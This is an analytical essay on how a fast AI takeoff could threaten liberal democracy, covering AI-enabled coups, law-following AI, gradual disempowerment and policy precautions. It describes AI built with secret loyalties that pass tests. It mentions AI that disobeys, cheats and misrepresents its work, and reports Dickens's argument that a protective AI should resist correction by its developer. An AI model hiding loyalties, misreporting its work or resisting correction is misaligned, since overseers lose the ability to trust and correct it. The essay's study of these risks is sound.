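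If AI progress ran ten times faster, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months did before, which is about the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the summer of 2026. A rival four months behind would then trail by roughly as much as GPT-4 trails the models of summer 2026.

This assumes that the leader has been progressing ten times faster for the whole four months. In the 17-month example, progress only reaches that pace at the end, so the gap is smaller. At the start, the leader's software is a little under twice as good as that of a rival four months behind. By the end of the 17 months, it is about 23 times as good, equivalent to about 20 months of progress at the old pace. If both had the same number of chips, the leader would also have about 23 times as much AI research labour. The gap grows even though the rival follows exactly the same path four months later.

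In practice, the rival might do better than this by copying. Companies hire each other's researchers, read each other's papers and train models on each other's output. Spies can also steal the models themselves. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power.

Davidson gives two reasons to expect less access to the best AI systems during an intelligence explosion. A company might decide that its chips are worth more for improving its own AI than for serving customers. And an AI system that is good at useful work may also be good at hacking, so the company or the government might restrict access to it. Either way, perhaps only a few hundred or a few thousand people would control the best systems. Rivals without access couldn't train on the output of these systems, so copying them would be harder.

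Dozens of serious AI developers are competing in several countries, so a messy struggle may well be more likely than a single winner. But a balance between AI powers would not necessarily protect the people living under them. The United States and the Soviet Union kept each other from dominating the world for four decades, but this did not give Soviet citizens free elections.

Competition between states could also be dangerous. Chan and colleagues write that existing checks work only as long as nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everybody else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, perhaps first in cyberspace. Rivals who expected this would have reason to threaten or attack the leader while they still could. A democracy that feared such an attack would be under pressure to keep its AI programme secret and under the control of a few officials.

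The arithmetic behind the widening lead is simple, but applying it to an AI takeoff is conjecture. No technology has yet accelerated in this way, and a large lead in software might not bring an equally large lead in weapons or political power.

### People who refuse orders

In March 1920, right-wing soldiers seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp the head of the German government. The army's leaders would not fight the rebels. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and workers across the country went on strike. He gave up after about four days.

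Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their decisions, and those people can refuse. In his interview with ECPS, Davidson says that soldiers have a duty to disobey illegal orders, and that officials who receive a dubious order can question whether it is lawful or carry it out so slowly that nothing happens.

AI could change this if it became good enough to do the soldiers' and officials' work, because its makers might design it for complete obedience. Davidson explored the danger with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways for a small group, or even one person, to seize power:

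- A political or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to the leader personally.
- The people who build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty to themselves. It might pass every test, go to work in the army or the ministries, and act for its makers later.
- A few people in a company or a government could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons, and use it to gain power step by step.

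A fast takeoff would make sole access more dangerous, since even a short lead would be worth more. It could also make secret loyalties harder to find. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them, though they call this uncertain. A lab with fewer human researchers would also have fewer people who could discover a plot and tell a journalist.

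Nobody has yet carried out a coup like this. Chan and colleagues note that today's AI sometimes disobeys instructions, cheats and misrepresents its work, so plotters would struggle to rely on it. Plotters also need to trust one another, and insiders often betray illegal plans. But AI would become reliable enough to use if alignment research succeeded in making it obedient, and the risk of betrayal would shrink as plots needed fewer people.

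Workers, like soldiers and officials, can refuse to cooperate, and this matters even when nobody is attempting a coup. Carvalho argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that the rich and powerful have always depended on other people's labour. With capable AI and humanoid robots, a country's output and military strength would no longer depend on the size of its population. The elite would then have less reason to pay for public education or to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs, and workers could put little pressure on them by striking.

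Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. Oil-rich countries provide some historical evidence for it. A government funded by oil also needs its people less, and many of these countries are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found North Sea oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government relies less on its people for income, though Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army.

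Replacing soldiers and officials with AI and robots is probably the slowest way a fast takeoff could weaken liberal institutions. Armies buy equipment slowly, governments are often late to adopt software, and factories have to build the robots. Humans would probably still hold most of these jobs at the end of a 17-month takeoff. Fear of a foreign rival could speed up the replacement, and a government in a hurry might not check carefully whose orders its new AI would follow.

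A leader also wouldn't need to replace everybody. Kapp had enough soldiers to hold Berlin, but not enough officials willing to run the government. AI will probably automate office work well before most physical work. With capable AI, a modern Kapp might run the ministries without their staff, though he would still have trouble operating the railways.

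## What could preserve liberal institutions, and would a slow takeoff be enough?

In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, Dickens sees two ways that liberal democracy might survive superintelligence. Either AI improves slowly enough for power to stay spread out, or the AI refuses to help anyone take over. He doesn't expect either to happen by default. For the slow route to work, he says, many people must control AI at every step of its development, and no new generation of AI can be strong enough to overpower all copies of the previous one.

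The conditions depend on each other. Suppose a company builds a new model and keeps it for itself. If the rest of the world runs millions of copies of the previous model, and together those copies are stronger than the new model, the company can't use it to take over. The copies don't help if the step between generations is too large, and if nobody outside the company has any copies, even a small step could be enough for a takeover.

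### How large a step is safe

A very crude calculation shows what "strong enough" might mean. Suppose an AI's strength is the number of chips it runs on multiplied by the quality of its software. If the leading developer has a share s of the world's AI chips, and everyone else runs the previous generation, the leader is stronger than all the others combined once its software is more than

(1 − s) ÷ s

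times as good as theirs. A developer with a fifth of the chips would need software more than 4 times as good. One with two fifths would need it to be only 1.5 times as good.

In the earlier example of a 17-month takeoff, a four-month lead in software gives a little under a twofold advantage at first and more than a fourfold advantage after about 13 months. A leader with a fifth of the chips would be weaker than everyone else combined until then and stronger afterwards. If progress never accelerated, the advantage would stay a little under twofold, which would be safe as long as nobody had more than about a third of the chips. But a leader with two fifths of the chips would be stronger than everyone else combined from the start, however slow the takeoff.

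Real conflicts are more complicated than this calculation. Defending a computer network may be easier or harder than attacking it, and the rest of the world would have to act together, which rivals often fail to do. Still, the calculation shows that Dickens's conditions concern how much each new model improves on the last and who has the chips, as well as speed. A takeoff could last for years and still fail to meet them if new models came rarely and each was far better than the one before.

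### Spreading AI widely

People outside the leading companies currently get control of capable AI mainly through open models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 these models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. At the index's average pace since late 2024, an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. So either the leading models improved unusually fast in early 2026, or four months understates how far behind the open models are. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

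Other measurements are less favourable to open models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Hacking would probably matter a great deal in the kind of conflict Dickens imagines.

These figures also leave out the models that companies keep for their own use, and they describe how AI spreads only at today's pace of progress. The lag is short partly because some companies choose to give their models away, and they could stop. People also need chips to run the models they download. Epoch AI finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so a person with a copy of a model may not be able to do much with it.

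Wide access lets criminals and terrorists use the AI too. If open models stay six or seven months behind, then by the spring of 2027 anybody could download a model about as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra and try to remove its safeguards.

A lag of a few months is arguably a decent compromise today, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix security flaws before attackers get equivalent models. A fast takeoff would spoil this compromise, because a six-month lag would let the leader get far ahead of everyone else, and a two-week lag would give hospitals and banks only two weeks to fix their software.

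A company can reduce misuse by keeping the model on its own computers and selling access, so that it can watch for abuse. Customers can then use the AI, but the company still controls it and could cut them all off at a critical moment. Dickens thinks wide distribution is probably not worth the added risk. That seems right for the most dangerous capabilities, but without wide distribution, his slow route lacks one of its two conditions.

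### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The other route is AI that protects liberal democracy itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would obey a law if breaking it might get their boss into trouble, but break it if nobody was likely to find out.

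Developers could train an AI agent to obey the law in general, without translating the statute book into code, because language models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability. Future agents could also look up recent court decisions or ask a lawyer about a hard case. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, under which people who act for someone else must still follow the law themselves.

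If AI agents followed the law, a would-be dictator could not get around disobedient soldiers and officials by replacing them with AI. Law-following agents could also prevent smaller abuses. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute. But the statute only applies to a "person", so if the warden were an AI and the state had strong immunity from lawsuits, the prisoner could not sue anybody.

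O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI is strongest in government, where an agency would have to show that an agent follows the law before using it. They also suggest that courts could cancel orders that came from AI henchmen, and that manufacturers could perhaps make chips that run only certified agents. Governments could avoid the problem by not using AI agents, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt this would last once foreign rivals used them.

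### Who decides what is lawful?

An AI agent that relied on its own reading of the law might act on conclusions that hardly any lawyer shares. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which would tie it to a human authority, but many of the rules that bind a president never come before a court. The agent would also have to leave factors such as the chance of bribing the judge out of its prediction.

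In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If the government's AI had to accept them all, a president who planned to stay in power illegally could first declare the plan lawful. But if it rejected one, it would be overruling an elected president on what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the AI should have to accept these interpretations.

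Judges could also become too powerful. If a single district judge could change how every government agent interpreted a law, many people would have reason to pressure that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. This is better than relying on one judge, but a coup can be over in days, which may not give a panel enough time to hear the case.

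People can also use the law to end democracy. In March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliamentary approval. The vote was hardly free, since the Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies. But German courts accepted the Act, so an AI that deferred to them would have accepted it too.

Some harmful conduct may also be legal because nobody could do it before. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of large numbers of AI agents learning to get round market manipulation rules that legislators wrote with humans in mind. A commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* thinks a superintelligence could get any political result it wanted by manipulating public opinion, without breaking any law. Another replies that several AI systems could police each other for such manipulation.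 Legislators could also ban the most harmful conduct, but they would have to act in time, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

### Protection and correction

AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. This is usually a safety feature, because the first version of anything complicated has mistakes. But a developer who can correct an AI that protects democracy can also remove the protection. Dickens concludes that such an AI would have to resist changes to that protection, even from its developer.

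Mistakes in that part would then be permanent. An AI ordered to protect elected governments might defend a president who had won by fraud, or block a constitutional reform that most citizens wanted. Dickens also worries that it would stop people from ever replacing liberal democracy with something better.

A LessWrong commenter suggests first building a corrigible AI researcher, then having it design an AI that nobody can turn against democracy. Dickens replies that this only shifts the difficulty to the AI researcher, which people would also have to trust. They would also have to trust whoever gave it instructions.

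Constitutions deal with a similar problem by making amendments difficult but not impossible. Developers could likewise agree that nobody may change an AI's protections without the consent of a court, a legislature and an outside auditor. But anyone with the model and enough chips could retrain it without their consent. Law-following AI is another compromise. People can correct its behaviour by changing the law, but it would also follow bad laws.

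This route also needs time. Legislators would have to require the protections, and inspectors would have to check the training, before the AI gave anyone enough power to ignore them. In a fast takeoff, we might have to rely on the developer to choose good protections voluntarily.

Companies already set some limits of this kind. Dean Ball, who used to work for the Trump administration, told Persuasion that Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon restricted the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon expanded the contract in July 2025 with much the same restrictions, but they have since become controversial. A company can also drop such limits from its next contract.

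### The case for liberalism

Goldstein and Salib are much more hopeful. In *Liberalism Forever* (Institute for Law and AI, August 2026), they argue that people who worry about the long-term future underestimate markets and democratic government. They compare these people to Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism, projected them forward and predicted a crisis. He was wrong because liberal societies responded with higher wages, wider political power and the welfare state, and nobody could have predicted the details.

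Their case for markets is partly about information. People often can't say what they would pay for something until they see it on sale. A superintelligent planner might be very good at processing information, but it would still need to see people's choices to learn what they want.

Goldstein and Salib's case for democracy starts from what leaders need to stay in power. A dictator who depends on a few generals can buy their loyalty with houses and cars. A prime minister who needs millions of votes can't afford to do this for everyone, so it is cheaper to provide roads and schools. They see no obvious reason for this to change in the far future.

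Goldstein and Salib also stress that democracies can correct their errors. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know the best policy. The losers of an election accept the result because they might win the next one. Goldstein and Salib think the ability to correct errors will matter even more in the far future, when people will be less sure what to do and a bad ruler who can't be voted out could live for a very long time.

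They do not claim that today's institutions would work unchanged. If every AI had a vote, for example, whoever bought the most chips could create enough AI voters to win an election. They suggest denying the vote to AI that merely carries out its owner's wishes, or limiting the share of votes that AI can cast.

These arguments are mainly about which institutions work best once a society has settled down. Goldstein and Salib say they are mainly interested in the far future. They also expect liberal institutions to cope with the transition, but they defend this claim much less, and their historical examples took decades. One example is the break-up of Standard Oil. The company controlled most American oil refining by about 1880, but Congress did not pass the Sherman Antitrust Act until 1890, and the Supreme Court did not order the break-up until 1911. A country can survive 30 years of an oil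 monopoly, but a similar monopoly on superintelligence might be impossible to break up after three years. Elections also take time to correct an error, and they can't correct one that leaves people unable to vote.

Goldstein and Salib respond to the fear that somebody could lock in their power permanently by noting that this would take an institution with unchallenged military and economic dominance, and that none has ever existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights are supposed to prevent one from arising. This is reassuring if those checks keep working throughout a takeoff, which Dickens disputes. Their case is therefore strongest for a slow takeoff, or for the period after any takeoff that liberal institutions have survived.

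### Losing power without a coup

People could still lose power in a slow takeoff without anybody seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, even if AI's abilities never leap suddenly and no AI has hostile aims.

Citizens could lose their leverage as workers, taxpayers and soldiers through a series of ordinary decisions. For example, a tax office might replace half its staff with AI and send refunds sooner, and a bank might please its customers by doing the same with its loan officers. Each decision may be sensible, and nobody involved wants less democracy. But after enough of them, the state could run without most of its citizens and would have less reason to care what they thought.

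Most rich countries would lose revenue as income from work fell. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment made up just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in the United Kingdom. If income from work fell by half and tax rates stayed the same, the US government would lose about a third of its revenue and the UK government almost a quarter, just as more people needed support.

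Governments could tax capital instead, at a cost. Dorrell cites an International Monetary Fund study of a 15% tax on capital income in Britain, which found that households' total income would fall by more than twice what the tax raised. A government that depended on taxes from a few AI companies might also listen more to those companies than to the public.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that Kulveit and colleagues' account, like similar ones, assumes that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But people may well interrupt that progress. American dockworkers have won protections against fully automated equipment by striking, and Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in their work after striking for nearly five months in 2023. However, these strikes worked because employers still needed the strikers, and workers whom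 AI can fully replace would have much less bargaining power.

Goldstein and Salib reply that voters do not want to starve, so they would vote for taxes and redistribution. The recipients would still be the economy's main customers, they argue, and companies would keep making what people wanted even if AI did all the work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that taxation could prevent starvation, but doubt that it would let people keep much political influence.

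Goldstein and Salib also argue that oil states are a poor guide to a country funded by taxes on AI, because an oil state typically owns its oil and needs only a few people to extract it. If private citizens owned the AI, the government would depend on them to pay their taxes, and they could threaten to shut down production. This is a good point if many people own AI, but if only a few do, only they would have this leverage.

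Goldstein and Salib then argue that ownership may not matter much, since a majority of voters could vote to tax or break up a company that owned all the AI. But this assumes that the company and the government would obey the vote. People obey election results partly because many others would refuse to cooperate with anyone who didn't, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this leverage. Goldstein and Salib show that gradual disempowerment is avoidable, especially if governments spread the ownership of AI early, but not that companies and governments would still obey election results once nobody needed the voters.

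### Rising wages before a collapse

People might not act early because automation may raise wages before it lowers them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines take over people's tasks in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. In the model, wages rise at first because the economy becomes more productive and people are still needed for the remaining tasks. Wages later fall because too many workers compete for too few tasks.

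In the long run, wages depend on whether the complexity of human work has a limit. If there is no limit and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. Wages can also fall before full automation if automation outpaces investment in the machines and buildings that make workers productive.

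Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 5 years and within 20, the ends of the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of human-level AI. Wages collapse in both scenarios. Korinek explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that in the 20-year scenario, wages grow at first but collapse before full automation is complete.

The 20-year case is more worrying politically. For years, a government could point to rising wages as evidence that its critics had been wrong about AI, and most voters might agree. By the time wages fell, workers would already have lost much of their bargaining power. In the 5-year case, the damage would be sudden and obvious to everyone, but it would still be a political danger. Dorrell notes that mass unemployment has been dangerous for democracies before. German unemployment was just over 30% in the year Hitler took power.

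The collapse results from the model's assumptions, and economists disagree about it. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing if societies reserved enough jobs for humans, such as priest and judge. Goldstein and Salib point out that people might still find well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, as long as there was more valuable work than AI could do. For example, people might still be paid to cut hair if all the available AI were being used to design medicines. They accept that this fails if AI competes for scarce things people need to live. If data centres can pay more for electricity and land than families can, a haircutter's wage may not be enough to live on.

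### What the extra time is worth

A slow takeoff would still be much safer than a fast one. A takeoff of ten years would include five elections to the US House of Representatives, while one of six months might include none. Courts could settle, through real cases, what law-following AI has to obey. Governments could move taxes from labour to capital and spread the ownership of AI while they still needed workers and workers could still strike.

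None of this would happen automatically. Governments would have to use the time, which is hard when things seem to be going well. They would also have to stop any one developer from getting too many of the chips, since a slow takeoff doesn't prevent that.

A slow takeoff would also give more time to people who want to concentrate power. A 17-month takeoff would probably end before anyone could replace an army's soldiers with obedient machines, but a ten-year takeoff might not.

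## Is it sound to plan on a slow takeoff?

It is unwise to adopt a plan that fails in a fast takeoff, even though it may be reasonable to expect a slow one. Some precautions require giving up little compared with what a fast takeoff could destroy. The better objections to taking them are that they might not work in time or might do harm themselves.

### Plans that assume there will be time

OpenAI made one of the clearest bets on a slow takeoff. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes his reasons. He thought an early start would help developers coordinate and would probably slow takeoff. A slower takeoff would give researchers time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and society time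 to adapt.

Later in 2023, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI's capabilities grow each year. A new organisation would back the agreement.

Altman has since written about much faster progress. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he called AI's help with AI research a larval form of recursive self-improvement (RSI), and said that doing a decade's research in a year, or a month, would obviously change the rate of progress. In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to pace itself. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to start early so that takeoff would be slow, but it now has a target date for automating AI research, which could make takeoff fast.

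Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that AI progress will be approximately continuous as computing power and research effort gradually increase. This lets researchers test safety methods on one system and expect them to work on a slightly better one. Continuity is a weaker assumption than slowness, and the paper allows for automated research that speeds up progress so much that people have very little time to react. It suggests that AI may then have to do more of the safety work. The plan could still fail in a fast takeoff if people had to approve each step and the steps came faster than they could check them.

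Legislators may rely on a slow takeoff without ever considering the question. When the EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI, it delayed the first of them by 16 months, almost as long as the whole takeoff in the 17-month example. However, these duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and lending, and would do little to restrain a superintelligence even if they applied today.

### The case for the bet

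*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to make the best case for OpenAI's view, though its two writers did not work there or fully accept that view. It agrees that a late start followed by a slow takeoff would be ideal, but argues that a late start makes a slow takeoff less likely.

One reason is *compute overhang*, the chips and money that developers could put into AI but have not yet used. If developers held back for ten years while chips kept getting cheaper, somebody could later use all that computing power at once, and AI might improve suddenly. Another reason is that an agreement between the leading labs seemed easier in 2023 than it would be later, because there were only a handful of them, all were Western, and most took the dangers of AI seriously.

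They also argue that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. Safety researchers learn more from experiments on powerful systems than from speculation about them, and governments tend to regulate things that already exist. So it could make sense to accept fewer years in total if more of them fall during takeoff.

One commenter on the post guesses that a pause gains six months at the present level of AI and loses three months at a more advanced level. Another thinks time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now. If both are right, the pause loses the equivalent of 30 months to gain six. On the first commenter's numbers, a pause would be worthwhile only if time during takeoff were less than twice as valuable as time now.

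This argument was reasonable in 2023, but it now supports the opposite conclusion. If AI is already speeding up AI research, the most valuable months are here or close, and anyone who accepts the argument should want to prolong them. The early start may also have increased the supply of chips instead of using up the overhang, because impressive products attracted the money to build more data centres. The years when coordination was supposed to be easiest have passed without any agreement between the leading labs to limit their pace.

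The main weakness of planning on a slow takeoff is that nobody can simply choose one. As one commenter points out, the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology. One of the post's writers conceded that companies probably have more control over when takeoff starts than over how fast it goes.

### What a precaution is worth

Suppose p is the probability of a fast takeoff, and L is the loss that an unprepared society could expect if one happened. If preparation would avert a share a of that loss and would cost C, it is worth doing when

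p × a × L > C

In 2025, superforecasters gave METR a median probability of 8% for a threefold acceleration before 2029, and AI experts gave a median of 20%. If preparation would avert a tenth of the loss L, it is worth spending up to 0.8% of L on it at a probability of 8% (0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008), and up to 2% of L at 20%. The tenth is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much preparation would help.

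Suppose a country thought the loss from a fast takeoff would be as bad as losing a year's output. It should then be willing to give up about three days' output to prepare if the probability is 8%, and about a week's output if it is 20%. Most people who worry about a fast takeoff would put the loss much higher.

The table shows the most that preparation could be worth, as a percentage of L.

| Probability of a fast takeoff | Preparation averts 1% of the loss | Averts 10% | Averts 50% |
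|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 8% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |

People argue mostly about how likely a fast takeoff is, but how well preparation would work matters just as much and may be even less certain. A precaution that would do nothing in a fast takeoff is useless as a hedge against one, however likely a fast takeoff is.

The formula also leaves out the effects of preparation in a slow takeoff. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 8%, the chance of something slower is 92%, so even small effects there matter. Even free preparation that averted a tenth of the loss in the fast case would not be worthwhile if it did harm equal to more than about 0.9% of L in every other case. But some precautions would help at any speed. For example, an inspector who found a hole in a lab's security would have been useful in the summer of 2026.

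### Does effort count for more if takeoff is slow?

Someone could accept that a fast takeoff is fairly likely and still plan only for a slow one, on the grounds that nothing they do would help in the fast case. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives an example with two possible worlds:

- A fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard. Humanity's chance of survival is 1% if companies hold back and zero if they accelerate.
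- Overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky. Acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%.

If both worlds are equally likely, acceleration gives an average chance of 25% and holding back gives 3%. With these numbers, acceleration is better unless the probability of the second world is below about 2%.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the fast world is hopeless. Suppose instead that holding back raises the chance of survival in the fast world from 10% to 30% and lowers it in the slow world from 60% to 50%. Then holding back is better unless the slow world is more than twice as likely as the fast one. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

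The objection is more persuasive for individuals than for governments. A scientist can only work on one thing at a time, so if her project needs ten years, she may be right to ignore takeoffs that would end sooner. A government can fund her project and also write an emergency plan for a faster takeoff.

Mowshowitz thinks a good plan must not depend on takeoff being fast or slow. A plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A safety institute would break this rule by spending its whole endowment by the end of 2027, and a parliament would break it by putting off all legislation until 2029.

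But Mowshowitz also says he hasn't seen any plan that would probably make superintelligence go well if somebody built it in 2027. If he is right, most preparation would prevent little of the loss in a very fast takeoff, and the most useful precautions would be those that slow the takeoff down.

### Harm that precautions could do

Emergency powers could damage the institutions they are meant to protect. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse badly designed rules to slow research at every company except one it favoured. A president with that power could help a loyal company build superintelligence first, which might be worse than having no rules.

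An expiry date is a common safeguard, but it does not always work. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent a few months after that date. Separating the powers would help. One body could measure whether AI had reached a dangerous level, another could order a pause, and a court could review the order within days. This might be slower than giving one official all three powers, but people could agree on the procedure in advance.

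Delaying AI also does harm, especially in medicine. Around 60 million people die every year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it six months later would mean about 3 million more deaths. Anyone proposing a pause should take this seriously.

But the same arithmetic can justify a delay. A six-month delay gives up half a year of medical benefits. If a catastrophe would deprive people of 50 years of those benefits, reducing its chance by one percentage point would offset that loss, even if the catastrophe did no other harm. This assumes that people would use the six months to make AI safer, which they might not. What they delay also matters, because limits on automated AI research would still let biologists use existing models to look for drugs.

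Dean Ball worries instead that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead governments to penalise the ordinary use of AI in research, and even to ban progress in fields like biomedicine. AI companies rely on AI for safety work, such as monitoring agents and finding security flaws, so a ban on using AI to improve AI could make AI less safe.

This is a good argument against a broad ban, but not against precautions in general. Ball himself wants laws to ensure that humans keep practical control over AI development, and he supports the disclosure of worrying incidents. It is harder to decide when such laws should apply. Progress could speed up tenfold while people were still choosing the tasks, so a law that applied only once humans had left the process could take effect too late. A limit on the speed of progress would avoid this problem, though regulators would need a reliable way to measure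 that speed.

### Reporting and outside auditors

Chan and colleagues propose that governments prepare measures and activate them as evidence emerges. Governments would start by requiring companies to report how far they have automated AI research, because outsiders currently depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

Companies would report what share of research contributions came from AI, how quickly their algorithms were improving, and the breakdown of research spending that economists need to estimate the returns to research effort. They would also have to disclose incidents involving AI that they use internally and explain how they decide to deploy it more widely.

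Reporting is cheap and would be useful at any speed, but annual or quarterly reports would be too infrequent. In the last three months of the 17-month example, software improves about 14-fold. By the time officials read a quarterly report, the company could be using a far stronger system than the one described. A better rule would require a new report each time efficiency doubled and an immediate report of any serious incident.

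A company's reports could also contain mistakes or omissions, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require outside evaluators to test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or place auditors inside certain companies. They compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which bases inspectors at nuclear power plants, and with the federal agency that supervises national banks.

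An on-site inspector can notice a sudden acceleration much sooner than someone who waits for a report, but this only helps if somebody acts on what the inspector finds. Federal Reserve supervisors identified serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them. AI auditors would need the power to stop a deployment, or direct access to someone who could.

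### Limits on how fast companies scale up

Reporting and audits can warn of a fast takeoff but don't slow it down. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI's capabilities may increase within a given period, or requiring adequate safety measures before a company continues. Regulators could work with data centres to develop ways to pause particular research workloads without shutting everything down.

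On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline of possible legislation with a more specific limit. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, and independent safety tests that would let the government block models it considered unsafe. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

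A wait like this would matter most late in a takeoff. Suppose that in the 17-month example each doubling of software quality requires a new model, and the lab makes no progress while it waits. Nine waits of two months would lengthen the takeoff to about 35 months, and nine waits of three months to about 44. The ninth doubling would take roughly two and a half to three and a half months instead of two weeks. Legislators could do much more in three years than in 17 months, especially if inspectors kept them informed.

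In practice, the gain would be smaller, because the lab could keep working with its previous model during each wait. It might also release fewer models with larger improvements, which would give institutions less chance to learn from small steps. A law could discourage this by making the wait longer for larger improvements. Still, requiring a wait is one of the few proposals that would directly slow a fast takeoff, and it would delay labs much less in a slow one, where new models would come less often.

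Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, replied that Congress should ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

### Verification and emergency plans

A limit in one country might let another take the lead, so Chan and colleagues recommend preparing tools to check whether companies and countries comply with agreements. Governments should start early because this could take years. A treaty signed in the middle of a fast takeoff would do little good if neither side could tell whether the other was complying.

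Countries could build some trust before then by sharing information about incidents and early signs of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues also think countries should make clear whether and how they would deter a rival from rapidly scaling up automated research. This could prevent a misunderstanding, but a country that threatened to attack a data centre might have to choose between war and admitting that it was bluffing, with little time for its leaders to think.

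Emergency plans are easier to prepare. Chan and colleagues suggest writing separate plans for a sudden loss of jobs, an international crisis and a loss of control over AI, and running war games to find out what would go wrong. A plan can settle who is allowed to act, how long their powers last and who can overrule them. People are likely to decide these things more sensibly before a crisis than during one. However, any vaccine factory or verification system that a plan relies on would still have to be built beforehand.

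They also want citizens and civil society groups to have timely access to AI that can help them detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. This would be useful even in a slow takeoff, when people might otherwise lose power gradually.

These precautions would need to work together. If officials received reports but had no power to intervene, they might only be able to watch a fast takeoff, and without reliable reports they would find it hard to use a power to pause research well. Most of the cost of verification and emergency plans comes before anyone knows whether they are necessary, so politicians will be tempted to put them off. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

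### What governments have agreed

Published accounts of the agreements that governments had reached by early December 2026 do not mention any limit on how fast AI may advance.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring worked. Each company is also supposed to hire an external auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the whole system.

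These measures are sensible and resemble some that Chan and colleagues propose. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. A company can choose an auditor it likes, and it breaks no law by ignoring the auditor's advice.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in the same month. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, which agreed to discuss risks and benefits and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The Americans called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese called it a dialogue on AI. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the American title doesn't necessarily mean the talks are about AI far beyond human ability.

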